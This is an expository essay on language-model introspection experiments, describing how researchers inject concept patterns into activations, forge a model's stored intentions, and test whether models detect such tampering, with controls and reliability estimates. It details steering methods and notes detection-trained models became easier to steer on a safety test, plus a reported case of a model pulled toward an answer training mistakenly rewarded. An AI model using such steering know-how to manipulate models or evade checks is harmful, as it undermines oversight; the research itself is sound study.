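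The complaint about the baseline is not very convincing, because people also get many of their baselines from others. They may learn from a doctor what a normal temperature is, and pilots learn their signs of hypoxia in a chamber that instructors control. If getting a baseline from someone else ruled out recognition, very few people could recognise a fever. The complaint also doesn't apply to the robot, which learned the shape of its own body. Its designers supplied only the range of possible shapes and a method of choosing between them.

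The complaint about meaning is stronger, and it seems correct for a parity circuit connected to a warning light. Like the parrot that says "That's red", the circuit infers nothing from its response. If the light's label were changed from "error" to "all well", the circuit would behave the same way.

The airliner's valve is a harder case, because relabelling its fault signal wouldn't change what the signal means. When the controller detects a fault in the sensor that measures the flap's position, it switches to using the motor's position. If it kept using the faulty sensor, it would put the flap in the wrong position. The signal's meaning therefore depends partly on how the controller uses it, and not only on what the engineers say about it. The engineers programmed this response, but that alone doesn't set it apart from a pilot's response, since instructors train pilots to put on a mask when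 their fingers tingle.

Still, the controller can infer very little from the fault it has detected. It doesn't infer, for example, that other sensors of the same age may soon fail, or that its readings over the past hour may be wrong. On Brandom's view, it probably doesn't recognise the fault, although it is hard to say how many such inferences would be enough.

The controller also has patterns only for the faults its designers considered. A new kind of fault might match none of them, or match the wrong one, much as two flipped bits turned a 12 into a 2. Many of the women in Coslov's survey had no explanation for how they felt, but they could still say that they didn't feel like themselves and look for a cause. Engineers could program the controller to report an unusual residual of unknown cause, but they would have to look for the cause themselves.

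## Language models asked whether their internal state was changed

Unlike the airliner's valve, language models were not designed to detect their own faults, so any ability to do so must be a by-product of their training. Talking to them is a poor way to find out whether they have it, because they learned from text full of people describing their states of mind and can imitate such descriptions whether or not anything in them has changed. Researchers therefore change a model's internal state themselves, so that they know the right answer, and then ask the model whether it was changed. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this with nine Claude models for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

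### Injecting a concept

A model computes its activations in a series of layers, each working on the results of the one before. At any one layer, the activations for a given piece of text are a long list of numbers. To inject the concept of bread, Lindsey did the following:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activations at one layer just before it starts to answer.
2. Do the same for 100 other words, and average the results.
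3. Subtract the average from the activations for bread. This removes what all such requests have in common and leaves a pattern that represents bread.
4. Multiply the pattern by a chosen strength, and add it to the activations at the same layer while the model works on a different text.

Suppose the list had only three numbers. If the activations for bread were 5, 1 and 3, and the averages for other words were 2, 1 and 4, the pattern for bread would be 3, 0 and −1. Injecting it at strength 2 would add 6, 0 and −2.

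In the main experiment, researchers told the model that they could inject thoughts into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. They then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the answer. Another model graded the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, claim a detection, and then name the right concept. The order mattered because a model could otherwise write "bread" for no apparent reason, read what it had written, and infer that the thought had been injected.

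Three of Lindsey's criteria for introspection, given earlier, are that the model's description of its state is accurate, depends causally on the state, and isn't inferred from the model's own output. The fourth is that the model represents the fact that it is in the state before it reports it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because that is the most likely word. The sentence is true, but the model did not represent the fact that it was in that state until it had produced the word.

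A yes-or-no question makes this less likely. The pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more probable, but it has no obvious connection to the word "yes". To answer yes when there is an injection and no when there isn't, the model has to compute something else about the pattern, for example that it doesn't fit the context. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence that the fourth criterion is met, because the experiments didn't locate the representation itself.

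### How often the models noticed

Claude Opus 4.1's success rate of about 20% was measured at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and the best injection strength. Lindsey tried many layers and four strengths, with 50 trials of each combination, and picking the best of so many results probably overstates the rate a little. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. Its true false positive rate could still be a few per cent, since a model with a rate of 3% would make no errors in 100 trials about one time in 20.

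A "no" from Opus 4.1 was very weak evidence that nothing had been injected. If we count only the successes as detections, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection from 50% to about 44%.

Injection might make a model more inclined to answer yes, as it did in the small Llama model described earlier. To check this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking 20 other questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model didn't answer yes any more often. Injection might also push the model towards the word "bread", which it can then say by claiming to detect a thought about bread. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. The model could now say "bread" without claiming a detection, but it still claimed one in 18% of 50 trials.

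Opus 4.1 was best at noticing abstract concepts such as justice and betrayal. It noticed no random patterns until they were as large as a concept pattern injected at strength 8, and even then only 9 in 100. Lindsey also tried subtracting concept patterns, and at a suitable strength the model noticed this about as often as ordinary injections. But the words it named, which included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible connection with what Lindsey had done. The model may have detected that something was there and made up what it was, which would still count as noticing an anomaly. The poor result with random patterns is more of a problem, because a random disturbance alters the model just as much as one that means "betrayal".

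The model also did far better with the main prompt, which described the kind of change it might undergo, much as instructors explain hypoxia to trainee pilots before lowering the pressure. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. A yes was only about twice as likely with an injection, so it is weak evidence of one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested introspection.

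An injected pattern comes from activations that a text produced, so the model might mistake it for something it has read rather than recognize a change in itself. Lindsey tested this by injecting a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asking it on some trials for the word it was thinking about and on others to repeat the sentence. All the models did much better than chance at getting both right, so the injection had not simply overwritten the sentence. But a model can report that it is thinking about bread while reading about a painting without detecting that the concept was injected.

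### Words put in the model's mouth

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the prompt didn't mention injected thoughts. It gave the model a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly, and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey wrote in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models typically said, correctly, that they hadn't meant to say it.

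Lindsey then injected the pattern for bread into the activations for the sentence, before the answer. Opus 4.1 called "bread" an accident much less often. In some cases it also made up a reason why it had thought of bread. Injecting the pattern later, during the question about whether the answer was an accident, had no similar effect.

The result makes sense because a model stores the values it computes for each word of a text and can use them later. The values stored just before an answer include a prediction of how the answer will begin, which Lindsey calls an intention. When the model has to judge whether it meant to say "bread", it seems to compare the word with this prediction. If it instead reread the sentence and worked out what it would have said, planting a pattern shouldn't change its answer, since the sentence is still there and the model can still copy it out correctly.

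That prediction is a record, in the sense used so far, and it gives the model a baseline from a moment ago. The record lasts only as long as the conversation and doesn't depend on a persisting identity. If a second computer running the same weights received the stored values halfway through, it would make the same comparison and get the same result.

The record can also be forged. The model detected the tampering when Lindsey had changed only the text, but it more often reported that nothing was wrong when Lindsey had also altered its internal state. Patients in the rubber hand experiment were misled by their intentions in a similar way. The copy of Clara with Dora's memories is perhaps a closer parallel, because her comparison was sound but somebody had given her the wrong memories.

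This ability seems separate from the ability to report injected thoughts. Planting an intention worked best at a layer slightly more than halfway through Opus 4.1, and it didn't work at the layer where the model best noticed injections. Lindsey concludes that the model has several narrow mechanisms for observing itself rather than one general faculty.

### A default "no" that gives way

A mechanism for noticing injections would have to detect activations that are unusual for their context and change the model's answer accordingly. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced such a mechanism in Gemma3-27B, a Google model with public weights. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and asked Lindsey's question. The model reported detecting an injection in about 39% of trials, and never did so when there was no injection. The detection rate ranged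 from 97% for trees to 0% for monuments.

The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, which are components that each respond to a particular kind of content. The path from the injection to the answer runs roughly as follows:

1. The injected pattern activates many features in the layers just after it. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers. The stronger the injection, the more active they become.
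2. From layer 45 onwards, other features push the model towards answering "No". The researchers call these gates. They are most active when nobody has injected anything.
3. The evidence carriers suppress the gates.
4. If they suppress them enough, the model no longer gives its default "No" and reports an injected thought.

Suppose the gates start at 10 and the model answers no as long as they stay above 4. If the pattern for trees activates evidence carriers that together lower the gates by 7, the gates drop to 3 and the model reports a detection. If the pattern for monuments lowers them by only 3, the gates drop only to 7 and the model answers no, even though some of its features have responded. These numbers are invented, but Macar and colleagues found that the gates were less suppressed for concepts the model failed to detect.

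There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each contributing very little. Some fit the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and changes of direction in informal writing. When the researchers switched off the evidence carriers for the most important gate, its activity roughly doubled. When they left the injection in place but reset the 200 strongest gates to their normal values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to the values they take during an injection, without injecting a thought, this tampering with the reporting mechanism made the model falsely report one in up to 25.1% of trials.

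Resetting the features that push most strongly towards "Yes" made no real difference. The model seems to report a detection because something removes its "No", rather than because something produces a "Yes".

The experiments also show that a bias towards answering yes can't fully explain the model's detections, though it may contribute. Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between the concepts in each pair, first in one direction and then in reverse. If the answer depended only on how far a pattern points in one particular direction, reversing the pattern would reverse its effect, and at most one of the two versions could make the model claim a detection. Both versions led to a detection in 23.3% of the pairs.

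Detecting an injected concept and naming it relied on largely different parts of the network. The researchers sometimes wrote the start of the model's answer so that it already reported a detection and the model only had to name the concept. With the gates reset, the model rarely reported a detection on its own, but it still named the concept in 46.2% of these forced trials, compared with 57.7% before the reset. So the model can contain the information needed to name an injected concept even when it reports that there is none.

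The circuit works much like the fan motor's fault detector, except that the motor's engineers wrote down how a healthy motor behaves. Gemma's standard is implicit in its weights and has to vary with the prompt, because activations that are normal for a recipe would be unusual for a tax form. The circuit compares the present state with what is usual in that kind of context, not with a record of how the model worked before, so it may detect only that something is unusual, not that anything has changed.

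### What post-training adds

Before post-training, Gemma3-27B could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. It claimed a detection in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with an injection, except at the highest strength, and in 42.3% of trials without one. The fully trained model claimed a detection about as often when there was an injection, but it no longer claimed one when there wasn't. Lindsey likewise found that none of the Claude models he tested before post-training claimed detections more often with an injection than without one.

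Macar and colleagues investigated which part of post-training matters, using OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from successive stages of its training. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In preference training, the model then sees a better and a worse answer to the same request and learns to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. The researchers also retrained the fine-tuned model in different ways on 5,000 pairs of answers. The table gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points.

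| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Difference |
|---|---|
| Developers' version after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Developers' version after preference training | +9.8 |
| Researchers' further fine-tuning on the better answers only | −13.5 |
| Researchers' preference training on the pairs | +14.4 |
| The same with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Preference training without any supervised fine-tuning | +8.4 |

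A negative figure means that the model reported a change more often when there was none than when there was one. The third and fourth rows are the most informative, because both versions learned from the same better answers, but only the one that also learned what made the other answers worse could tell whether its state had been changed. The subject of the answers hardly mattered, since the effect remained when the researchers left out any one topic. They did not find out why learning from contrasts has this effect.

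Gemma3-27B also detected injections best when it answered in its usual role as an assistant. When the researchers swapped or removed the roles, it detected fewer injections but still made no false claims. When they turned the exchange into a story or a dialogue between characters named Alice and Bob, it began to report injections that had not happened.

One interpretation is that post-training gives the model a self-model, and that it notices an injection because the injection doesn't fit. Another is that post-training only gives it a steady answer. A text predictor has no settled answer when asked whether it detects an injected thought, because a story in which a scientist asks a machine that question could go either way. If its answer already varies from trial to trial, an injection has no visible effect. Once training has fixed the answer at "No", a disturbance that changes it will be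 visible. The experiments do not settle which interpretation is right.

The second interpretation explains the gates, many of which respond to text that precedes a negative answer. It also explains why the role matters, since the model learned its default answer as an assistant. But a model that always answered "No" would detect nothing, so training must also have made the model stop answering "No" when its activations are unusual. Macar and colleagues found that the most important gate responded much less distinctively to injections before post-training. In Claude at least, unusual activations change the answer to a question about injected thoughts but not to one about breathing underwater.

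The gates therefore track something about the model's own state, and the model uses them to answer. By the definition used here, that is a self-model, but an extremely small one. It needs to contain little more than whether the current activations are unusual, and nothing about the model's character or how it normally answers. A richer self-model should affect more than the answer to one question. For instance, it might make the model less sure of other answers it gave during the injection.

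### Training a model to notice

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect injections. Half the training examples contained an injected concept, which the model had to identify. In others, the prompt suggested the wrong concept, the injected pattern was random noise, or there was no injection at all. The researchers then tested the models on 121 concepts that had not appeared in training. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, compared with 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. Two of the smaller models reached only 50.0% and 43.3%. None of the seven reported an injection when there was none.

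The ability was narrower than one would expect from these figures. Researchers can extract a pattern for a concept in several ways, and the results may point in quite different directions. The cosine similarity of two patterns is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rates were 64% to 96% for patterns with a similarity of about 0.7 or more to those used in training, but never more than 9% for patterns with a similarity below 0.3. So the model had learned to recognise a particular family of disturbances, much as the valve's controller recognised only the faults its designers had considered. It had also learned to answer no to random noise, which suited the purpose of the study, even though adding noise to a model's activations also alters them.

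Learning to detect injected patterns didn't help the models resist them. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked factual questions while injecting patterns that pushed five of the models towards a particular wrong answer. All five gave that answer more often after detection training than before. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. The rates rose partly because strong injections made the untrained models produce gibberish, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The trained model they examined on a safety test was also easier to steer.

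So what these models learned was not a self-model that they could use to correct themselves. They resemble a patient who says her arm is paralysed but still tries to use it. The researchers suggest that the model reports the disturbance through one path while the disturbance continues to affect its other answers through another.

The training itself also altered the model substantially. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although weakening the training's effect by a tenth raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection. The model had learned to report patterns in its activations. Whether models can report changes to their weights is a separate question.

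Macar and colleagues tried a much lighter kind of training. They left the weights of Gemma3-27B unchanged and learned a single fixed pattern, which they added to its activations all the time. This raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, again without false positives. But the fixed pattern is itself a permanent injection. When the researchers injected nothing else, the model reported no injected thought, as they had trained it to. It had learned to treat one alteration as normal in order to detect others.

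### Signals that don't reach the answer

Models may also detect more changes than they report. When Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma3-27B's trained tendency to refuse requests, it detected many more injections, though it also made some false claims. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings, and this training seems to hide part of their ability to detect injections.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for signals that never reached its answer. They changed Lindsey's procedure by injecting a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance, and removing it before asking the question. Any sign of the injection therefore had to come from the values stored during the first part, the same kind of record that made the Claude models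 accept "bread".

An injection raised the probability that the model would answer yes only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But the researchers also converted the activations at intermediate layers into word predictions, as if each layer were the last. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" was much higher after an injection than without one. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The researchers suggest that post-training may be responsible, but they didn't test this.

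The answers depended heavily on the prompt. When it included a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probability of a yes rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. A vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient got even better results, and the text that helped most with that question was meaningless filler, so the document may not have helped by giving the model the concepts it needed. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document made the answers less accurate.

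The model also did about as well when the researchers wrongly told it in the prompt that they had retrained its weights. It could apparently detect some effect of the injection but could not tell what kind of intervention had caused it. It relied on the prompt to identify the cause.

These signals may not mean that the model noticed the injection. Injection hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions, but it shifted the probability of a yes by up to 25.8 percentage points for questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In some conditions this shift was larger than the one for the question about injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could also use the late layers to identify which of nine concepts they had injected. This worked almost perfectly for programming but never for cats or bread. They accept that this shows only that traces of the concept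 persist, not that the model recognises them.

### Correcting itself without being asked

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, looked for signs that five models could notice something was wrong without being asked. They asked each model to explain how to do something while steering its activations towards an unrelated topic throughout the answer. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

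This model restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without an injection, so the injections were causing the restarts.

But the model may have noticed the problem just by reading its own answer. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic beginnings of such answers and gave them to the same model without any injection, as if it had written them. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in matching trials with the injection. When it restarted, its answer improved about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% with the injection. So the model can notice that an answer has gone wrong without access to its internal state, and the injection makes noticing less likely.

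These restarts would fail Lindsey's third criterion, but a system can fail it and still recognise an alteration, as someone can when she learns from her husband that she has become irritable. However, the restarts don't attribute the mistake to an alteration. "I made a mistake" is only about the answer, and a model that had misread the question could say it too. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but not more successfully, so the phrase alone is very weak evidence that a model has recognised an alteration.

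After the model restarted, it stayed on topic better than the preceding text could easily explain. The researchers compared answers that continued from the model's own correction with answers that continued from an equally long on-topic passage, with the injection running in both cases. Relevance scores averaged 54.5 after the correction and 30.4 after the passage, compared with 8.7 for answers that had neither to continue from. The correction may just be a more effective reminder than ordinary text, or correcting itself may start some process in the model that counteracts the injection.

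The injection experiments above all used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not apply to newer ones. For 2026 models, there are instead reports of odd behaviour during training. *Claude Opus 4.6 is Driven*, a commentary on Anthropic's report on that model, mentions that the model sometimes alternated between a correct answer it had worked out and a wrong one that its training had mistakenly rewarded. That alone would show a conflict in the model, not that the model had noticed one. *Answer Thrashing*, which summarises a similar report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes something closer to noticing. The model set out to write a particular word, wrote a different one, acknowledged the mistake, and then made it again, sometimes many times. Its text expressed confusion and even distress. It usually recovered, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer.

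These cases are interesting because nobody had injected anything or asked the model about itself, and Opus 4.6's trouble came from its training. Similarly, N.S. could detect that his paralysed arm had failed to move but could do nothing about it. But both reports are second-hand, and neither case has a control like McKenzie's. Both the intended answer and the wrong word may have been in the text, where the model could read and compare them. To recognise an alteration, it would also have to attribute the wrong words to a change in how it works rather than to a series of separate slips.

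## Detecting something odd and knowing one was altered

A man who starts to hear ringing may be hearing an alarm in another building, may have a cold that has blocked his ears, or may have taken far too much aspirin, which can cause ringing. The sound might be much the same in each case. If he concludes that a drug has affected his hearing, he is relying on something besides the sound, such as the empty packet on the table.

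A language model's activations may be unusual because the prompt is strange, because the problem is unusually hard, or because somebody has interfered with them. Lindsey's main experiment couldn't separate these causes. Every trial either was ordinary or contained an injection, so "my state is unusual" and "someone has altered my state" were true in exactly the same trials. A model that could detect only an anomaly would have scored as well as one that could also identify the cause.

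### A prompt in place of an injection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt was odd but the model had not been altered. In this "gaslight" condition, they left the model's activations alone and began the prompt with lines urging it to talk about a concept. For olives, the lines told it that it was obsessed with olives and couldn't stop thinking about them. A model that detects injections should answer that there was none, while a model that detects only oddity will probably report an injection.

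They tested five models with public weights on 32 concepts, using the layer and strength at which each model detected injections best. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B passed the usual two-way test, since they often reported an injection when there was one and rarely when there was none. But they also reported injections in many of the gaslight trials. Gemma-3-27B never reported an injection in ordinary trials, but it reported one in 10.9% of trials with an injection and 48.5% of gaslight trials, so a pushy prompt was over four times as likely as a real injection to produce a report.

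One might defend the models here. If a prompt has just told a model that it can't stop thinking about olives, "you injected a thought" is arguably closer to the truth than "you did nothing", and the model had no other answer to choose. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a three-way version. They told the models that a third of the trials would contain an injection, a third a manipulated prompt and a third neither. With one of two wordings, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows, in per cent:

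| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a concept | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

When there was an injection, the model answered "manipulated prompt" almost as often as "injection". If all three types of trial were equally common, "manipulated prompt" would be right 32% of the time, which is no better than guessing. "Injection" would be right 58% of the time, so that answer did carry some information about the cause. But with the other wording the model was close to chance, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

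The last row suggests another reason for caution. The model said nothing had happened in more than half of the trials where the manipulation was visible in the prompt. It could have spotted this without access to its own states, so it may have failed partly because it didn't understand the task. Llama-3.1-70B also detected injections best at layer 2 of 80, where an injection may have much the same effect as changing the words in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.1 did best about two thirds of the way through its network, but Singh and colleagues could not test it because outsiders have no access to its activations.

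They conclude that passing the two-way test is not evidence that a model can introspect, which is a weaker claim than that these models can't. They expect that training could teach a model to pass the three-way test, but they wouldn't accept even that as evidence of introspection, because the model might have learned to recognise the mark that injections leave without representing its own states. Conversely, a model might monitor its states accurately without knowing what caused them. This possibility limits what the three-way test can show about introspection, but not about recognising an alteration, since a system that doesn't know the cause doesn't know that it has been altered.

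### Three quarters of the wrong guesses were "apple"

A model that detects an injection may not be able to identify what was injected. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Detection varied greatly with the layer. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of these answers at any layer, even though the graders accepted related concepts, such as "weather" for "lightning".

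Neither model reported an injection in unaltered trials, but Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama had 50, so their actual false positive rates could still be several per cent.

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Both models named common, pleasant, concrete things whatever the researchers had injected. If they had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes should have been close to it, as when someone trying to recall "violin" says "cello". When simply asked to name a word, Qwen says "apple" with a probability of 97%, so it may default to that word when it has no better guess. This doesn't explain Llama's mistakes, because Llama doesn't have this default.

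Two further experiments support the view that noticing an injection and naming the concept are separate. In one, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the concept. This helped both models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. Without an injection, the stray word never led to a false report, so one odd word was not enough to set off the signal, though in other models a whole paragraph about olives was. The second experiment measured how quickly Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came later, with the average reaching 43 words at one layer, perhaps because the injection took time to push the model away from "apple".

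Lederman and Mahowald compare this with how people explain their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which something influenced people's behaviour and they then explained it wrongly. In one, volunteers took a dummy pill that they were told would cause palpitations, and then received electric shocks. They tolerated four times as much current as others did, presumably because they blamed the pill for their pounding hearts. When asked why, only three of 12 mentioned the pill. One of the others recalled playing with radios as a child and thought he must have got used to electricity.

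Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess which words in a list had influenced participants' later answers. The outsiders' guesses agreed well with the participants' own, but neither matched the words that had actually influenced the answers. The participants seem to have been applying the same common-sense theories an outsider would, rather than observing the causes of their answers.

The comparison fits the models' guesses about content only loosely, because a guess like "apple" is not much of a theory. It fits their guesses about causes better. In one control, Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands, then injected an ordinary concept and asked whether it had hands it could feel. At one layer and strength, it said yes 29% of the time. The injection had evidently disturbed it, and it accepted the explanation that the question offered.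 Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model made a similar mistake when they told it that they had retrained its weights, though they had in fact injected a concept.

### Does injection just make models say yes?

Qwen's imaginary hands also raise the suspicion that injection makes a model agree to anything. Researchers usually check for this by asking factual questions whose answer is no. Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, argues that counting the answers is not a good enough check. A model gives each possible answer a score, and the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" determines how likely it is to say each. If the gap is *d* and these are the only two answers, the probability of a yes is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>). Suppose an injection raises the gap by three points on two questions:

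| Question | Gap before | Gap after | Chance of yes before | Chance of yes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −8 | −5 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Did you detect an injected thought? | −2 | +1 | 12% | 73% |

The injection had the same effect on both scores, but someone who only counted answers would conclude that the model now reports injections and still answers correctly that the Earth is round. The numbers in this example are invented, but Hahami and colleagues measured such gaps in Llama 3.1 8B and found that both shifted by almost the same amount. With the strongest injection at the earliest layer, the gap rose by 3.19 points for the question about injections and by 3.22 for factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

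Results varied more among the 14 other models Sridharan tested. On average, injection shifted both types of question equally, but individual models differed widely in opposite directions. In one small Qwen model, the question about injections shifted by 4.14 points more than the factual ones, while in a larger Qwen model it shifted by 2.83 points less. An average difference near zero is therefore poor evidence that no model detects anything.

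Sridharan's own explanation is that injection makes models less certain, so a confident "yes" or "no" shifts towards the opposite answer. In several models, injection did make "yes" a less likely answer to questions such as whether the Earth is round, which a simple bias towards "yes" can't explain. But if injection only narrows the gap between "yes" and "no", it can't raise the chance of a "yes" above 50%. Gemma3-27B reported an injection in 97% of the trials in which Macar and colleagues injected the concept of trees, so something else must have contributed there.

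The controls most like the original question are harder to explain away. At many layers, an injection made Qwen and Llama say that *another* model had received a thought as often as it made them say so of themselves. In up to 16.3% of coherent trials, Qwen answered that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still believe that Qwen really detects injections at some layers, because it reported its own injections there more often than it accepted any of these claims. In an earlier version of their paper, they also took the gap between answers about "you" and "another model" as evidence that the model has direct access to its states. They lost confidence in this after discovering that the question about another model was much longer, and that an equally long question about Qwen itself also got few reports.

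A better reply to the charge of yes-bias is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which of ten sentences had received an injection. They moved the injection through all ten positions so that a preference for a particular sentence or number couldn't raise the score. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. It could do both only when the injections were in early layers.

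These results show that information about the disturbance reaches the answer, since a general push towards yes couldn't produce them, but they don't show that the model identified the kind of disturbance. The model was already told in the question that one sentence had an injected thought, so it only had to find the odd one out. A useful addition would be to word one of the other nine sentences strangely. If the model picked that sentence as readily as the one with the injection, it would be detecting oddity in general.

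Researchers also disagree about when the injection should stop. A comment under Sridharan's article, by one of Pearson-Vogel's group, objects that he left it running while the model answered, which adds noise to the answer and makes the injected word more likely whether or not the model has recognised anything. Lederman and Mahowald tried stopping the injection before Qwen began to answer. Qwen still reported injections almost as often, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. So Sridharan seems to be right that a continuing injection supplies many of the correct names, but it isn't needed for detection.

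### Is a reliable signal enough?

Singh and colleagues argue that accurate reports don't prove that a system represents its own states. In their example, a model's activations become larger whenever someone injects a concept, and a simple rule makes it write "my activations were altered" once their size passes a threshold. The rule could be right every time even if it only causally links large activations to a certain sentence. Before concluding that the model represents its own processing, they would want evidence that the signal also responds to other kinds of abnormality and that the model uses it, for instance by becoming less confident in its other answers. They would also want to test whether the signal depends only on activation size, by making the activations large without an injection and injecting a concept without making them large.

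In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova goes further and holds that genuine introspection needs a subject that persists and can't be wrong about whose state it is reporting. Someone who feels angry, for example, may wonder why, but not whether the anger is hers or her neighbour's. Zakharova criticises what she calls the lightweight account of introspection, on which a system only has to represent its current mental states in a way that helps it control its behaviour. She objects that this account would include many self-regulating systems that clearly don't introspect.

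Lederman and Mahowald's control with another model looks like a failure of this kind. Qwen attributed a disturbance in itself to another model. It may only have been agreeing with the question, but its report was still about the wrong system. Zakharova's demand for a persisting subject is less relevant to detection. The copy of Clara could compare two states without having persisted from one to the other, even though her claim to have been altered was false.

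The opposing view is that knowing about an alteration takes only a reliable signal and a correct belief about its usual cause. The man with ringing ears may not know how aspirin affects the inner ear. But if his ringing nearly always comes from too much aspirin, and his doctor has told him so, he can know that the drug has affected his hearing. He still has to judge that the ringing isn't a sound from outside, but he can do this by plugging his ears.

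The weaker view seems better for knowledge of an alteration. A woman can learn from her husband that she has become irritable, so it would be odd to require introspection whenever her evidence comes from inside her. Singh and colleagues don't deny this, since their standard is for introspection. But the weaker view depends entirely on the signal being reliable, and the gaslight trials cast doubt on that. A threshold on the size of activations works in a laboratory where only injections make them large, but it fails when users' strange prompts have the same effect. A model in that position would do better to report that something is unusual and then look for an explanation in the prompt.

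### What a report is worth

How much anyone should believe a report also depends on how common alterations are. Suppose that a model detects 20% of alterations, roughly Claude Opus 4.1's best result, and has a false positive rate of 3%, about the highest that fits its record of no false reports in 100 trials. Suppose too that someone has altered it in one case in 1,000. In 100,000 cases, we would expect:

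| | Model reports an alteration | Model reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered cases | 20 | 80 |
| 99,900 unaltered cases | 2,997 | 96,903 |

Only 20 of the 3,017 reports are true, so the probability of an alteration after a report is only about 0.7%. A report is still evidence of an alteration, because it raises the probability from 0.1%. If an experiment altered the model in half the trials, the same model's reports would be right 87% of the time.

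The absence of a report is also weak evidence that nothing was altered. If the chance of an injection is 50% beforehand, a "no" from Opus 4.1 lowers it only to about 44%. If the model never makes a false report, any report would prove that it had been altered, but most alterations would go unreported.

A perfect record in ordinary trials may not help much if strange prompts are common. Gemma-3-27B never falsely reported an injection in ordinary trials, but suppose that one prompt in 100 is as pushy as those about olives and one case in 1,000 involves a real injection. At the rates found in its injection and gaslighting trials, in 100,000 cases the model would report about 11 of the 100 injections, but it would also report an injection for about 485 of the 1,000 pushy prompts. Only about 2% of its reports would be true.

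Asking the model again would help only if its errors were independent. With the first set of figures, four independent reports would make an alteration about 66% likely. But if a strange prompt caused the first false report, it would probably cause the other three as well.

If one case in 1,000 is altered and a model detects 20% of alterations, its false positive rate must be below about one in 5,000 for a report of alteration to be more likely true than false. To be reasonably sure the rate was that low, researchers would have to run about 15,000 unaltered trials without a false report. The trials would also have to include strange prompts about as often as users write them, or they would miss a likely source of false reports.

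## What a language model can say after its weights are changed

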